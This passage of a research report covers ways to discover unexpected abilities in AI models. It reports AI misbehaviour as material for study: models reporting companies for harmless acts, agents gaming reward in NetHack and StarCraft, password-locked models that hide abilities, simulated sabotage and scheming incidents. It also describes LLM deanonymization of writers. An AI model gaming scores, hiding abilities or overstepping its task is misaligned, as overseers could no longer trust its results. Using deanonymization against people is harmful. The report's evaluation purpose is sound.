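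Afkanpour and colleagues mention a rule that would suit this purpose better, the *upper confidence bound*. It adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each capability's predicted score and selects the capability with the highest total for testing. If the multiple is 2, a capability with a prediction of 70% and an uncertainty of 5 points gets 80, while one with a prediction of 55% and an uncertainty of 20 points gets 95. The rule would select the less certain one, because the model could turn out to be very good at it. The selection would still be limited to a list that o4-mini had written in advance, but the researchers hope to let later versions add capabilities during the search.

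### Looking for hard questions and unusual rankings

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, have GPT-4 look for topics on which models do badly or rank in an unusual order. For each topic, GPT-4 writes 50 questions, and a candidate model answers them. GPT-4 then sees the accuracy on every topic so far and proposes five more that it expects to be harder. After eight rounds, AutoBencher runs all the models on the proposed topics and picks the one with the highest value of

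novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separability measures how far apart the models' scores are. Novelty is closely related to the forecasts in this report. To calculate it, AutoBencher predicts the models' scores on the new questions from their scores on existing tests, then subtracts the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 1. Novelty is 0 if the existing tests predict the ranking perfectly.

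AutoBencher's tests correlated 27% less with the predicted rankings than tests written by people did, and they were 22% more difficult. Novelty rose from 0.05 to 0.39 in history and from 0.24 to 0.84 in mathematics. However, Li and colleagues' figures show a lower error rate on the new multilingual questions than on existing ones. On questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, Google's Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests to 16, while OpenChat-3.5, a much less prominent model, rose from 8 to 2.

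A search for abilities should look for surprises like OpenChat's result, although knowing about Fordism is hardly a new kind of ability. But AutoBencher calculates novelty only at the end, because the calculation needs results from every model. During the search, GPT-4 looks for topics with low accuracy, which leads it towards weaknesses. To find abilities, an evaluator could reward topics on which a model scores above its forecast. The evaluator might also drop AutoBencher's rule that a topic's Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views. The rule keeps out trivia, but an ability that nobody has noticed is unlikely to have a popular article.

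### Evolving tasks and models together

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a method that changes the models as well as the tasks. It starts with at least three versions of the same base model, such as one trained further on code and another on mathematics. It makes new models by blending the parameters of two existing ones and adding small random changes. Meanwhile, a larger model writes new tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how many of the current models succeed.

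AC/DC keeps models that do well on different tasks. Its main measure is *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Coverage rises with the number of attempts even if no model has learned anything. On a question with four options, eight random guesses will include the right answer 90% of the time. So the fairest comparison for a group of eight evolved models is one ordinary model answering eight times. The table shows differences averaged over four families of base models.

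| Eight evolved models compared with | Coverage | After choosing one answer |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model of the same size, eight attempts | +2.0 points | +1.1 points |
| A larger model from the same family, one attempt | +10.2 points | −0.3 points |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | +3.0 points | −7.2 points |

The advantage over the larger models disappears when the group must choose a single answer, so much of it probably came from having more attempts. The group also does better than one model given eight attempts, which is better evidence that the evolved models have different strengths, but this gain is small.

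Dai and colleagues also give examples of "new capabilities", meaning questions that only their evolved models answered correctly. On one of these, a physics question, most of the other models' answers exceeded the limit of 1,024 tokens. AC/DC had evolved its models under a limit of 512 tokens, which favoured short answers. The other models might have solved the problem with a higher limit, so the result could easily reflect the token limit rather than a new capability.

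Three expert reviewers judged 68.9% of a sample of 47 AC/DC tasks to be unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10.2% of a sample of real benchmark questions. They judged 97.8% of the new tasks to be correct. But AC/DC removes any task that none of its models can solve. An evaluator using the method should keep those tasks and retry them on each new model.

### Searching for tendencies

Other automated searches look for unusual behaviour instead of abilities. An ability is what a model can do when something prompts it to try, while a *tendency*, or propensity, is how often it behaves a certain way across a stated range of situations. For example, a waiter may be able to overcharge customers but never do it. One confirmed success can show an ability, but measuring a tendency requires a representative sample of those situations.

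AutoBencher can also search for tendencies. When Li and colleagues used it to look for harmful requests that models fail to refuse, the models went along with 38% of its requests, compared with 28% for HarmBench, an existing collection. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains "investigator" models to write prompts that bring out a particular behaviour, such as making up facts. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, starts from a researcher's short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any tools the model being tested needs, and tries different turns in the conversation. A judge model scores the transcripts for signs of deception and other worrying behaviour. In Anthropic's first tests, some models tried to report a company for wrongdoing even when its actions were harmless, such as dumping clean water in the sea.

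Anthropic's Bloom is designed to measure a behaviour that a researcher has already named. It generates many situations in which the behaviour might occur, then estimates how often it occurs and how serious it is. Researchers can use Petri to find a strange behaviour, then use Bloom to estimate how common it is. That estimate applies only to the situations Bloom generates, which may be quite different from those that arise in actual use.

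These searches can also reveal abilities. A model that quietly sabotages a simulated project is able to do so, at least in the simulation. If it never does, it may lack the skill or have no tendency to use it. To find out which, an evaluator would have to tell the model to attempt the sabotage.

### Can a search go beyond its own models?

A search run by language models is limited to tasks that the proposer can generate and answers that the judge can identify as correct. It might therefore miss the abilities that would surprise us most.

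This is less of a problem for difficulty than it seems, because writing a problem is often easier than solving it. A proposer that can't find the factors of 8,051 can still write the question by multiplying 83 by 97, and a simple program can check the answer. Li and colleagues apply this to mathematics by having GPT-4 write code that calculates each answer, while the models being tested must answer without code. Their reviewers found errors in about 3% of the mathematics questions and 5% of questions overall.

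Checkable answers also protect against a bad judge. In one of the successes from ACD's main run, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three drawings. The front view appears to be 7 units high and the side view is 5 units high, so no object fits both, but ACD accepted GPT-4o's pyramid. The judge can also make the opposite mistake, which could hide a real ability. In another example, it rejected 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, although both are correct. Lu and colleagues say such errors can come from trouble reading the answer.

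But an evaluator who keeps only the checkable tasks will miss abilities such as negotiation, where the right answer is hard to write down. An automated search could also worsen the existing bias towards easily graded tasks by producing thousands more of them.

A stronger proposer, or several different ones, should widen the search. Claude Sonnet 3.5 explored areas that GPT-4o had not, so Lu and colleagues recommend combining proposers. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using a panel of models to write and check the tasks. The benefit of using several models depends on how much they differ in what they miss. If three judges each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time, but if they shared misconceptions from training on the same web pages, the figure could be close to 20%.

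The best way to find new kinds of task is to give models material from outside. For AutoBencher, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia articles, and ChatGPT answered only about 60% of them correctly. It scored over 97% on an earlier test whose questions a model had written from memory. ACD's prompt, by contrast, forbids the model that proposes tasks to download data or read files.

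Wikipedia mostly covers things that people already know about, so an evaluator looking for stranger abilities would need other sources. A proposer given a book of German songs and their tunes might propose translating the songs so that they can still be sung, and a program with a pronouncing dictionary could check much of the rhythm. To find the hypothetical model that spots biological threats, somebody would have to think of supplying genomes that a laboratory has already tested, and the proposer could then ask the subject to sort them. The laboratory's results would settle whether the subject was right, so neither the proposer nor the judge would need to understand how it sorted them.

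### Would newer models search better?

None of these four studies reports results for a model released in 2026. Newer models are better at programming, so they should write fewer faulty tasks and scoring rules. They may also think of a wider range of tasks, but the models they test have improved too. A 2026 model may be no better at anticipating what another 2026 model can do than GPT-4o was at anticipating its own abilities.

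The test conditions would certainly need to change. ACD uses only tasks with a single exchange of text and limits each response to 1,000 tokens, while recent models often reason for much longer. With ACD's original settings, a search could generate a task that would reveal an unexpected ability and still record a failure, much as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

A fair trial would use a proposer from 2025 to search for abilities in a model from 2026, without telling it what people have since discovered in that model. If the search found most of the abilities that had surprised users, that would be good evidence that an older model can anticipate the abilities of a newer one. If it missed them, researchers could check the record of proposed tasks to see whether the proposer never suggested the right task or the judge misread the result.

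## Finding unexpected abilities through human exploration, records of use and model internals

An automated search can try only the tasks that its proposer invents. People sometimes discover an ability by accident, when a model does something odd while they are using it for another purpose. Evaluators can make this more likely by giving people time to explore a model without a fixed task. They can also draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, look through records of use, or compare a new model's internals with an old one's.

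### Recognising the author of a text

A language model can sometimes work out facts about a writer that the text doesn't state. Janus, a pseudonymous explorer of language models, and others call this ability "truesight". *Truesight*, a LessWrong post named after it, gives the example of a model inferring from one paragraph that the author is a non-native English speaker, probably from northern Europe, who works in finance and is writing on a phone.

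Some early stories came from people writing with GPT-4's *base model*, the version trained only to predict text, before further training turned it into a chatbot. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, reportedly wanted help with a draft, and the character the model was playing kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. A programmer reportedly gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and it soon produced a link to her drafts that contained her name. It is unclear whether records of either session survive.

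Janus then tried a test that anyone with access to the model could repeat. Janus pasted in a comment by Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer on AI, added the words "comment by", and looked at the probability of each possible next word. *Language Models Model Us* reports that the base model assigned "Gwern" a probability of 92% after about 300 words of text.

When the model read a comment by Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, it gave only a 6% probability that she was the author, but this was about 1,100 times the probability it gave her after reading someone else's comment. In davinci-002, a weaker base model, the ratio was about four. A forecaster tracking this ratio could have seen the ability to identify authors growing before any model named Barnes reliably, but someone would first have had to think of that ability.

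Gwern was an easy case. He had written over 11,000 comments on LessWrong, and the comment's subject more or less gave away the site.

Base models made the ability easier to notice because they continue a text in whatever way seems likely, and a blog post often continues with a byline or a link. Developers train chatbots to avoid unsupported claims, so a chatbot often declines to guess. But the ability remained after this training. When another user asked the public GPT-4 chatbot to complete the byline, it named Gwern in all ten tries. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists several posts from 2026 about Claude Opus 4.7 recognising particular writers. Exploring a base model helped people think of the test, which they could then run on a chatbot.

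A model that can tell who is writing will predict text better, because the author affects which words come next. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch on each author's works. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. A forecaster who asked, as Steinhardt did, which abilities would help a model predict its training data might have thought of truesight in advance.

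### What controlled studies measured

The anecdotes prompted *Language Models Model Us*, which tested GPT-3.5 on essays from an old dating site. The model read about 300 words by each person and gave a probability for each possible answer about the author. The table compares the model's predictions with a baseline based only on how common each answer is in the population. A lower Brier score is better.

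| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Age (over or under 30) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

GPT-3.5 did much better than the baseline on the first three traits. On age, it was right more often than the baseline but too confident when it was wrong. On sexuality, it did worse than always guessing "straight". The anecdotes alone would have suggested a more general ability.

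The researchers also checked whether GPT-3.5 was relying on words that gave away the author's gender, or on having seen the essays in training. Removing essays with such words lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%. On student essays too new to have been in the training data, accuracy was 80%, though the drop may be because those essays were on set topics.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model with web search could identify the person behind an anonymous profile. They summarised the posts of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The model correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

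These users were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The agent could also search the web, so the result doesn't show how much a model can infer from writing alone. Lermen and colleagues think it used the same clues a skilled investigator would, but worked much faster and more cheaply. Looking at what human professionals do can therefore help predict what a model might do, but it is a poor way to predict how often people will be able to afford it.

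Once researchers know about an ability, they can work on defences. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an agent explain how it recognised who wrote news articles, then used its explanations to rewrite the articles so that their authors were harder to identify.

### How people noticed other surprises

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers working on them. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved.

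The physicist Mario Krenn recognized a surprising result because he had expected a specific number. In 2014, he wrote a program to search for complex forms of *entanglement*, a quantum link between particles, by assembling virtual experiments from standard optical equipment and calculating their results. The program could use two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons linked in three ways, so Krenn assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later, the program had found an experiment that reached 10.

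After days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn worked out what had happened. In the program's design, either crystal could produce all four photons, and which crystal they came from provided an extra link. A physicist had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know about it, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Krenn might have overlooked the result of 10 if he hadn't had the limit of 9 in mind.

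In another case, an agent got a suspiciously good score through an unexpected ability, rather than the one the score seemed to show. Researchers trained it to play the dungeon game NetHack, where it had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time. When the researchers looked at its games, they found that it never left the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the scoring program counted a success.

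A model can also behave unexpectedly while its score looks normal. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings among documents on programming and start-ups. Claude found it, then added that the sentence seemed so out of place that it might be a joke or a test of whether Claude was paying attention. The test scored only whether Claude found the sentence, so an employee learned about the remark by reading the answer. Researchers training agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II saw the agents' rewards rise as planned. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents were running out of the area where they had control so that the game's built-in AI would take over and fight for them.

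Comparing scores with forecasts would probably have flagged Krenn's result and the NetHack agent, but not the other two. Evaluators should therefore also read a random sample of transcripts with ordinary scores. Before each session, explorers should write down what they expect, because they can easily revise a vague expectation afterwards without noticing.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of stories about programs that evolve by mutation and selection, concludes that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". But its organisers gathered them through an open call for surprises, so the collection has the same selection bias as any list of famous surprises.

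### Drawing out abilities a model already has

Truesight was easier to see in a base model than in a chatbot. More generally, evaluators can search for unexpected abilities by varying the elicitation set-up and looking for large changes in the results.

One of the simplest options is to change the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. Another option is to let the model try many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a coding model up to 250 attempts at each software repair and counted the repair as a success if any attempt passed the tests.

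Changes to the surrounding software can matter just as much, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News users to a large set of LinkedIn profiles by comparing summaries of both. They then added a step in which a model reasoned about the most promising candidates before choosing one.

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
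| One sentence added to the prompt | Arithmetic word problems (a 2022 version of GPT-3) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Up to 250 attempts instead of one | Repairing software (DeepSeek-Coder-V2) | 15.9% | 56% |
| Reasoning about the best candidates | Share of Hacker News users matched, with 99% of matches correct | 4.4% | 45.1% |

Making many attempts helps only if something can pick out the right answer. The software repairs came with tests that could do this, but an evaluator would have to read and judge each of 250 interpretations of a poem.

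Further training can draw out more of a model's abilities than prompting, but it can also teach the model something new. One way to study this is to hide an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even ones with different passwords.

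That last result suggests that fine-tuning on one task might reveal abilities the evaluator hasn't named. However, the researchers created all the locks in much the same way, and an ability that no one locked deliberately may be hidden for some other reason. To check whether training revealed an ability or taught it, an evaluator can fine-tune a weaker model on the same examples. If the weaker model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the ability.

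### Hidden abilities in small image models

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues observed a model acquire an ability before it could use it on request. They trained small image generators on simple pictures, such as large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each paired with a description of its size and colour. The training data had no small blue circles, but the researchers repeatedly asked the models for one during training.

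At first, the generator could not make small blue circles at all. Later, it could make them if the researchers either pushed the model's internal representation of the request further towards blue or asked for a stronger blue than any in the training data. Ordinary requests for a small blue circle started to work only after further training.

The researchers also plotted the generated pictures by size and colour as training progressed. The path turned sharply at about the point where the tricks began to work. An evaluator who tested only ordinary requests would have dated the ability too late, and might have said it emerged suddenly, even though the model had already learned most of what it needed.

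It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, whose abilities are much harder to separate into something like size and colour. The techniques also depended on the researchers knowing what to look for. They could identify the direction that represents "blue" inside the model, but nobody can do that for an ability that has not been named.

### Looking through records of use

Millions of users try things that no evaluator would think of, and the developer usually has a record of them. The difficulty is that nobody can read that many conversations, and users expect them to stay private. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, uses a language model to do most of the reading. It works in four steps:

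1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Clio turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information.
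4. Clio arranges the clusters into broader groups, which analysts can browse on a map.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. When Anthropic ran it on a million real conversations with Claude, programming was the most common use, but there were also small clusters on interpreting dreams, preparing for disasters and running games of Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also helped Anthropic find a group of accounts producing spam for search engines, where the pattern across the accounts was obvious even though each conversation looked harmless.

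These discoveries concern what people ask for, rather than what Claude can do. To look for abilities, an analyst could have the summariser also record signs of success, such as a program that ran or a user who expressed surprise. Both signs can mislead. For example, fluent nonsense often surprises users, while someone who gets a brilliant answer may say thanks without expressing surprise.

Clio's privacy rules also make rare abilities harder to find. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves an unusual ability, and Clio shows only clusters with at least 50 conversations. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten relevant ones, so Clio would drop them or merge them into a broader cluster. It would almost certainly not have shown the case of the programmer whose unpublished drafts GPT-4 recognised.

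Dropping the privacy rules would be a bad solution, partly because truesight could reveal who the users are. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, and it seems to have identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly. A better compromise might be for a model to flag strange successes inside the developer's secure system, and for the developer to then ask the users involved for permission to look further.

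Outsiders can use only what people make public. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search public sources for incidents of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't want. Researchers could collect reports of unexpected abilities the same way, although people mostly post what they find entertaining or alarming.

Records also cover only what users try. If nobody gives a model genomes, its records won't show whether it can spot biological threats in them. And by the time an ability appears in the records, people already have access to it.

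### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can reduce the last problem by releasing a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February and the largest in November, with two others in between. This gave researchers time to study possible misuse. But some abilities may appear only in the largest version, and to find those it is better to give the full model to a small group first.

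The size of that group limits what it can find. If an ability shows up once in 100,000 conversations, the first 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of including it, while a million would include it ten times on average. Santiago Aranguri, quoted by thezvi in *AI #168*, points out that a harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts will likewise rarely surface before release but will inevitably appear afterwards. His team says it can estimate such rates with 30 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling needs. The method requires knowing which behaviour to measure, because it measures that behaviour in a less safe version of the model, where it is common, and extrapolates back.

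A small group can do better than we would expect from these numbers if its members have unusual expertise. A hundred geneticists, musicians and locksmiths who try a model on material from their own work might find more unexpected abilities than ten thousand people who ask it for help with emails. Staged release works only while the developer controls access, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

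### Comparing the insides of two models

Developers could look for some new abilities before anyone uses the model by checking what has changed inside it, which is called *model diffing*. As a model reads text, it computes large sets of numbers called *activations*, which are hard to interpret directly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *crosscoder*, a separate, simpler network that describes the activations of two models with a shared list of *features*. A feature is a pattern that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a question about medicine.

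Researchers run the same text through both models and train the crosscoder to reconstruct their activations. For model m, the reconstruction is

b_m + f₁d₁,m + f₂d₂,m + …

Here f₁ is how active the first feature is on this piece of text, and is the same for both models. The vector d₁,m is what that feature adds to the activations of model m, and b_m is a constant. Training minimises the squared errors for both models plus a penalty on each feature. The penalty is a constant times f × (|d_A| + |d_B|), where |d_A| and |d_B| are the lengths of the feature's vectors in models A and B. It pushes the crosscoder to use only a few features at a time, and to shrink a feature's vector in any model where the feature does little to reduce the error.

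A feature's share in model B is then

|d_B| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

A share near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 suggests that only B does. For example, a feature for French text with a length of 1.1 in A and 1.0 in B would have a share of 0.48. A feature active on genomes, with lengths of 0.02 in A and 0.95 in B, would have a share of 0.98. Researchers would then look at the text that most strongly activates the genome feature and try to work out what it represents.

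Some features seem new only because of errors in the method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty had sometimes shrunk a feature's vector to zero in the base model even though the base model had the feature. At other times, the crosscoder had split one shared feature into two that each seemed to belong to a single model. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, they found more convincing chat-only features, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

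Comparing a chatbot with its own base model is relatively easy, but a new release often has a different design from the last. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different designs by reserving some features for each model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

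Most of these discoveries concern how models tend to behave, and none is a clear case of a previously unknown ability. A feature that is active on genomes may show only that the model can tell a genome from other text, not that it can do anything useful with one. A model can also gain an ability without forming a new feature, by learning to combine old ones in a new way.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's behavior by strengthening or suppressing it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared a model's activations before and after training on bad advice, and found a feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model behave badly, and suppressing it made the retrained model behave better. To test an ability in the same way, researchers could suppress the genome feature and check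 whether the model gets worse at sorting dangerous genomes from harmless ones. But they would need a sorting test to do this, and a good score on that test would already show the ability.

### Choosing between the four routes

| Route | Main cost | When it can start | Best suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human exploration | Skilled people's time | Before release, and even before chat training | Strange abilities that show in open-ended use | Rare abilities, and any outside the explorers' interests |
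| Elicitation | Many test runs, and sometimes further training | Before release | Abilities that someone already suspects | Abilities without a name or a test |
| Records of use | Privacy protection and access to the records | After the first users have access | Abilities that many users come across | Uses too rare to form a cluster, and successes that users don't notice |
| Model diffing | Access to both models' internals, computing power and expert time | During or after training | Abilities that depend on a new internal feature | New combinations of old features |

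Exploration and elicitation are the best places for most evaluators to start, because they need only ordinary access and others can try to repeat a success. Model diffing has the least evidence behind it as a way of finding abilities, but it could still help explorers decide where to look, especially when they have only a week to examine a new model with hundreds of unfamiliar features.

Like automated search, all four routes depend on someone supplying the right material or suspecting the ability. Even a crosscoder can't show a feature for genomes unless the text it learns from includes genomes. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from collecting unusual material, such as sheet music or factory sensor readings, than from adding another search method.

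## Checking a surprising result and estimating what remains unseen

A search that tries thousands of tasks will turn up many successes, and some of them will be luck or faults in the test. An evaluator can put six questions to each one, starting with those that are cheapest to answer:

1. Is the scoring right?
2. Was the answer in the training data, or did the prompt give it away?
3. Does the success survive small changes to the task?
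4. Does it repeat on fresh questions?
5. Did the model do the work, or did its tools?
6. Do older models succeed with the same elicitation?

### Two claims from 2023

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models had developed *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. He had tested them on stories in which a character believes something false. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), GPT-3.5 got 93% of such tasks right, about as many as a nine-year-old. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes Kosinski's conclusion as controversial. Either the ability had emerged without anyone aiming for it, or the classic tests don't measure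 it in people.

That June, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on questions from MIT's degree courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The test used a random sample of 288 questions without images, drawn from 4,550 questions across 30 courses. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, began to doubt the method within an hour of looking into it, and Zhang, Florin and colleagues later withdrew the paper.

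### Is the scoring right?

GPT-4 graded its own answers in the MIT test by comparing them with the official solutions. Chowdhuri and colleagues, along with some outside experts, regraded 96 of the answers GPT-4 gave without worked examples. They judged about 58% correct, 32% wrong, and the rest invalid or mostly correct. The original paper had reported 90% for GPT-4 without extra help. The regrading was unfinished and nobody had double-checked it, but grading mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

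GPT-4's perfect score on MIT questions was suspicious because some of the questions were unanswerable. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), a Chinese news report, describes at least ten that nobody could have solved from the information given. One was labelled a variation on "problem 2", but problem 2 wasn't included. A model that gets full marks on such a question has either seen the solution or been graded incorrectly. Evaluators could deliberately include a few unanswerable questions in a test to detect both problems.

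Reading the exact prompts also helps. The MIT code had swapped two inputs, so one prompt to GPT-4 had the text of the exam question after "You are" and an expert's name where the question should have been.

Even a correct score can mislead if it is compared with the wrong group. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on the American bar exam. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays were graded. Compared only with people who passed the exam, GPT-4 ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays.

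### Did the model already have the answer?

Some of the MIT prompts revealed the answers. When GPT-4 failed a question, the researchers added the three most similar questions in their collection to the prompt, with solutions. Many of these examples were almost identical to the failed question, which made them too similar for a fair test.

GPT-4 tried again on each question it had not yet got right, and the reported score rose from 90% to 100% through these extra stages. The code printed by 新智元 allows up to 15 graded answers per question, from three simulated experts who each get three prompts and two rounds of self-criticism. Someone guessing at random on a question with four options would be right at least once in 15 tries 98.7% of the time. About 16% of the test was multiple-choice.

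The paper was withdrawn for reasons beyond these errors. Three professors among its co-authors published a statement that ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." They said that their colleague Iddo Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, although he had been told of problems that needed correcting (Wccftech, 2023). One of them also said that MIT's instructors had not given permission to use their course materials (iSchools, *News Feature*, 2023).

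Finding a fault in a test removes that test's evidence for an ability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The claim may have been closer to the truth than the flawed test could establish. EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) reports that systems like GPT-4 could correctly answer up to 85% of assessment questions at that Swiss university.

Leaks through training data are harder to find than leaks through prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of BIG-bench, according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. When a developer doesn't publish the data, outsiders can still compare scores on questions published before and after the data's cutoff date. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* reports that GPT models do much better on coding problems from before the cutoff.

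*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* argues that a model can solve a problem with much shallower reasoning if it has seen very similar ones, even if the exact question was not in its training data. This is a particular worry for the theory-of-mind result, because psychologists have been publishing stories like the one about Sam for decades.

### Does success survive small changes?

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details of Kosinski's stories so that the right answer changed too. He then looked at the probability GPT-3.5 gave to each completion of "She believes that the bag is full of".

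| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend she trusts told her that it contains popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

In Kosinski's version of the Sally–Anne test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket. But when Ullman changed the story so that both men leave and come back, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark also thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself. We would expect this mistake from a model that had learned the usual ending of such stories.

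Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then completely fails at 213 × 261, he says, we shouldn't credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because it has probably memorised a table. This is a good rule when the altered task needs only the ability being tested, but if the task also needs something else, the failure could come from that.

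Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, studied the transparent-bag case by altering the story a little at a time. They found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. It is debatable whether this is a gap in theory of mind or in common sense about transparent containers, but it is a narrower fault than being unable to reason about beliefs at all.

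Altered tests need checking too. Ullman initially reported that GPT-3.5 also got the transparent bag wrong when asked to complete a sentence about which food Sam was delighted to find. He later noticed an extra space in his prompt. Without it, the model favoured popcorn, the right answer, by 58% to 36%. Evaluators should therefore include changes that ought to make no difference, such as different names or spacing, to see how much the answers vary. Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* recommends changes that people handle easily and models often don't, such as adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem.

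### Does it repeat on fresh questions?

Suppose a search generates 1,000 tasks, and the model being tested can't do any of them but guesses each answer correctly 20% of the time. If a discovery requires three correct answers out of three, the model has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of passing each task by luck, so about eight tasks will look like discoveries. If it requires five out of five, the expected number is less than one. The next table compares these rules with the one in Lu and colleagues' Automated Capability Discovery, which required at least three correct out of five. The last column is for a model that has the ability and answers 80% of questions correctly.

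| Rule for a success | Lucky passes in 1,000 tasks | Chance that a real ability passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 8 | 51% |
| At least 3 out of 5 | 58 | 94% |
| 5 out of 5 | 0.3 | 33% |

The strictest rule removes nearly all the lucky passes but also two thirds of the real abilities. Using the lenient rule first and then retesting whatever passes works better. If the model must answer at least six of ten fresh questions correctly on each retested task, about 0.4 lucky passes remain on average, and 91% of the real abilities get through both stages. The retest adds about 600 questions to the original 5,000, plus ten for each real ability.

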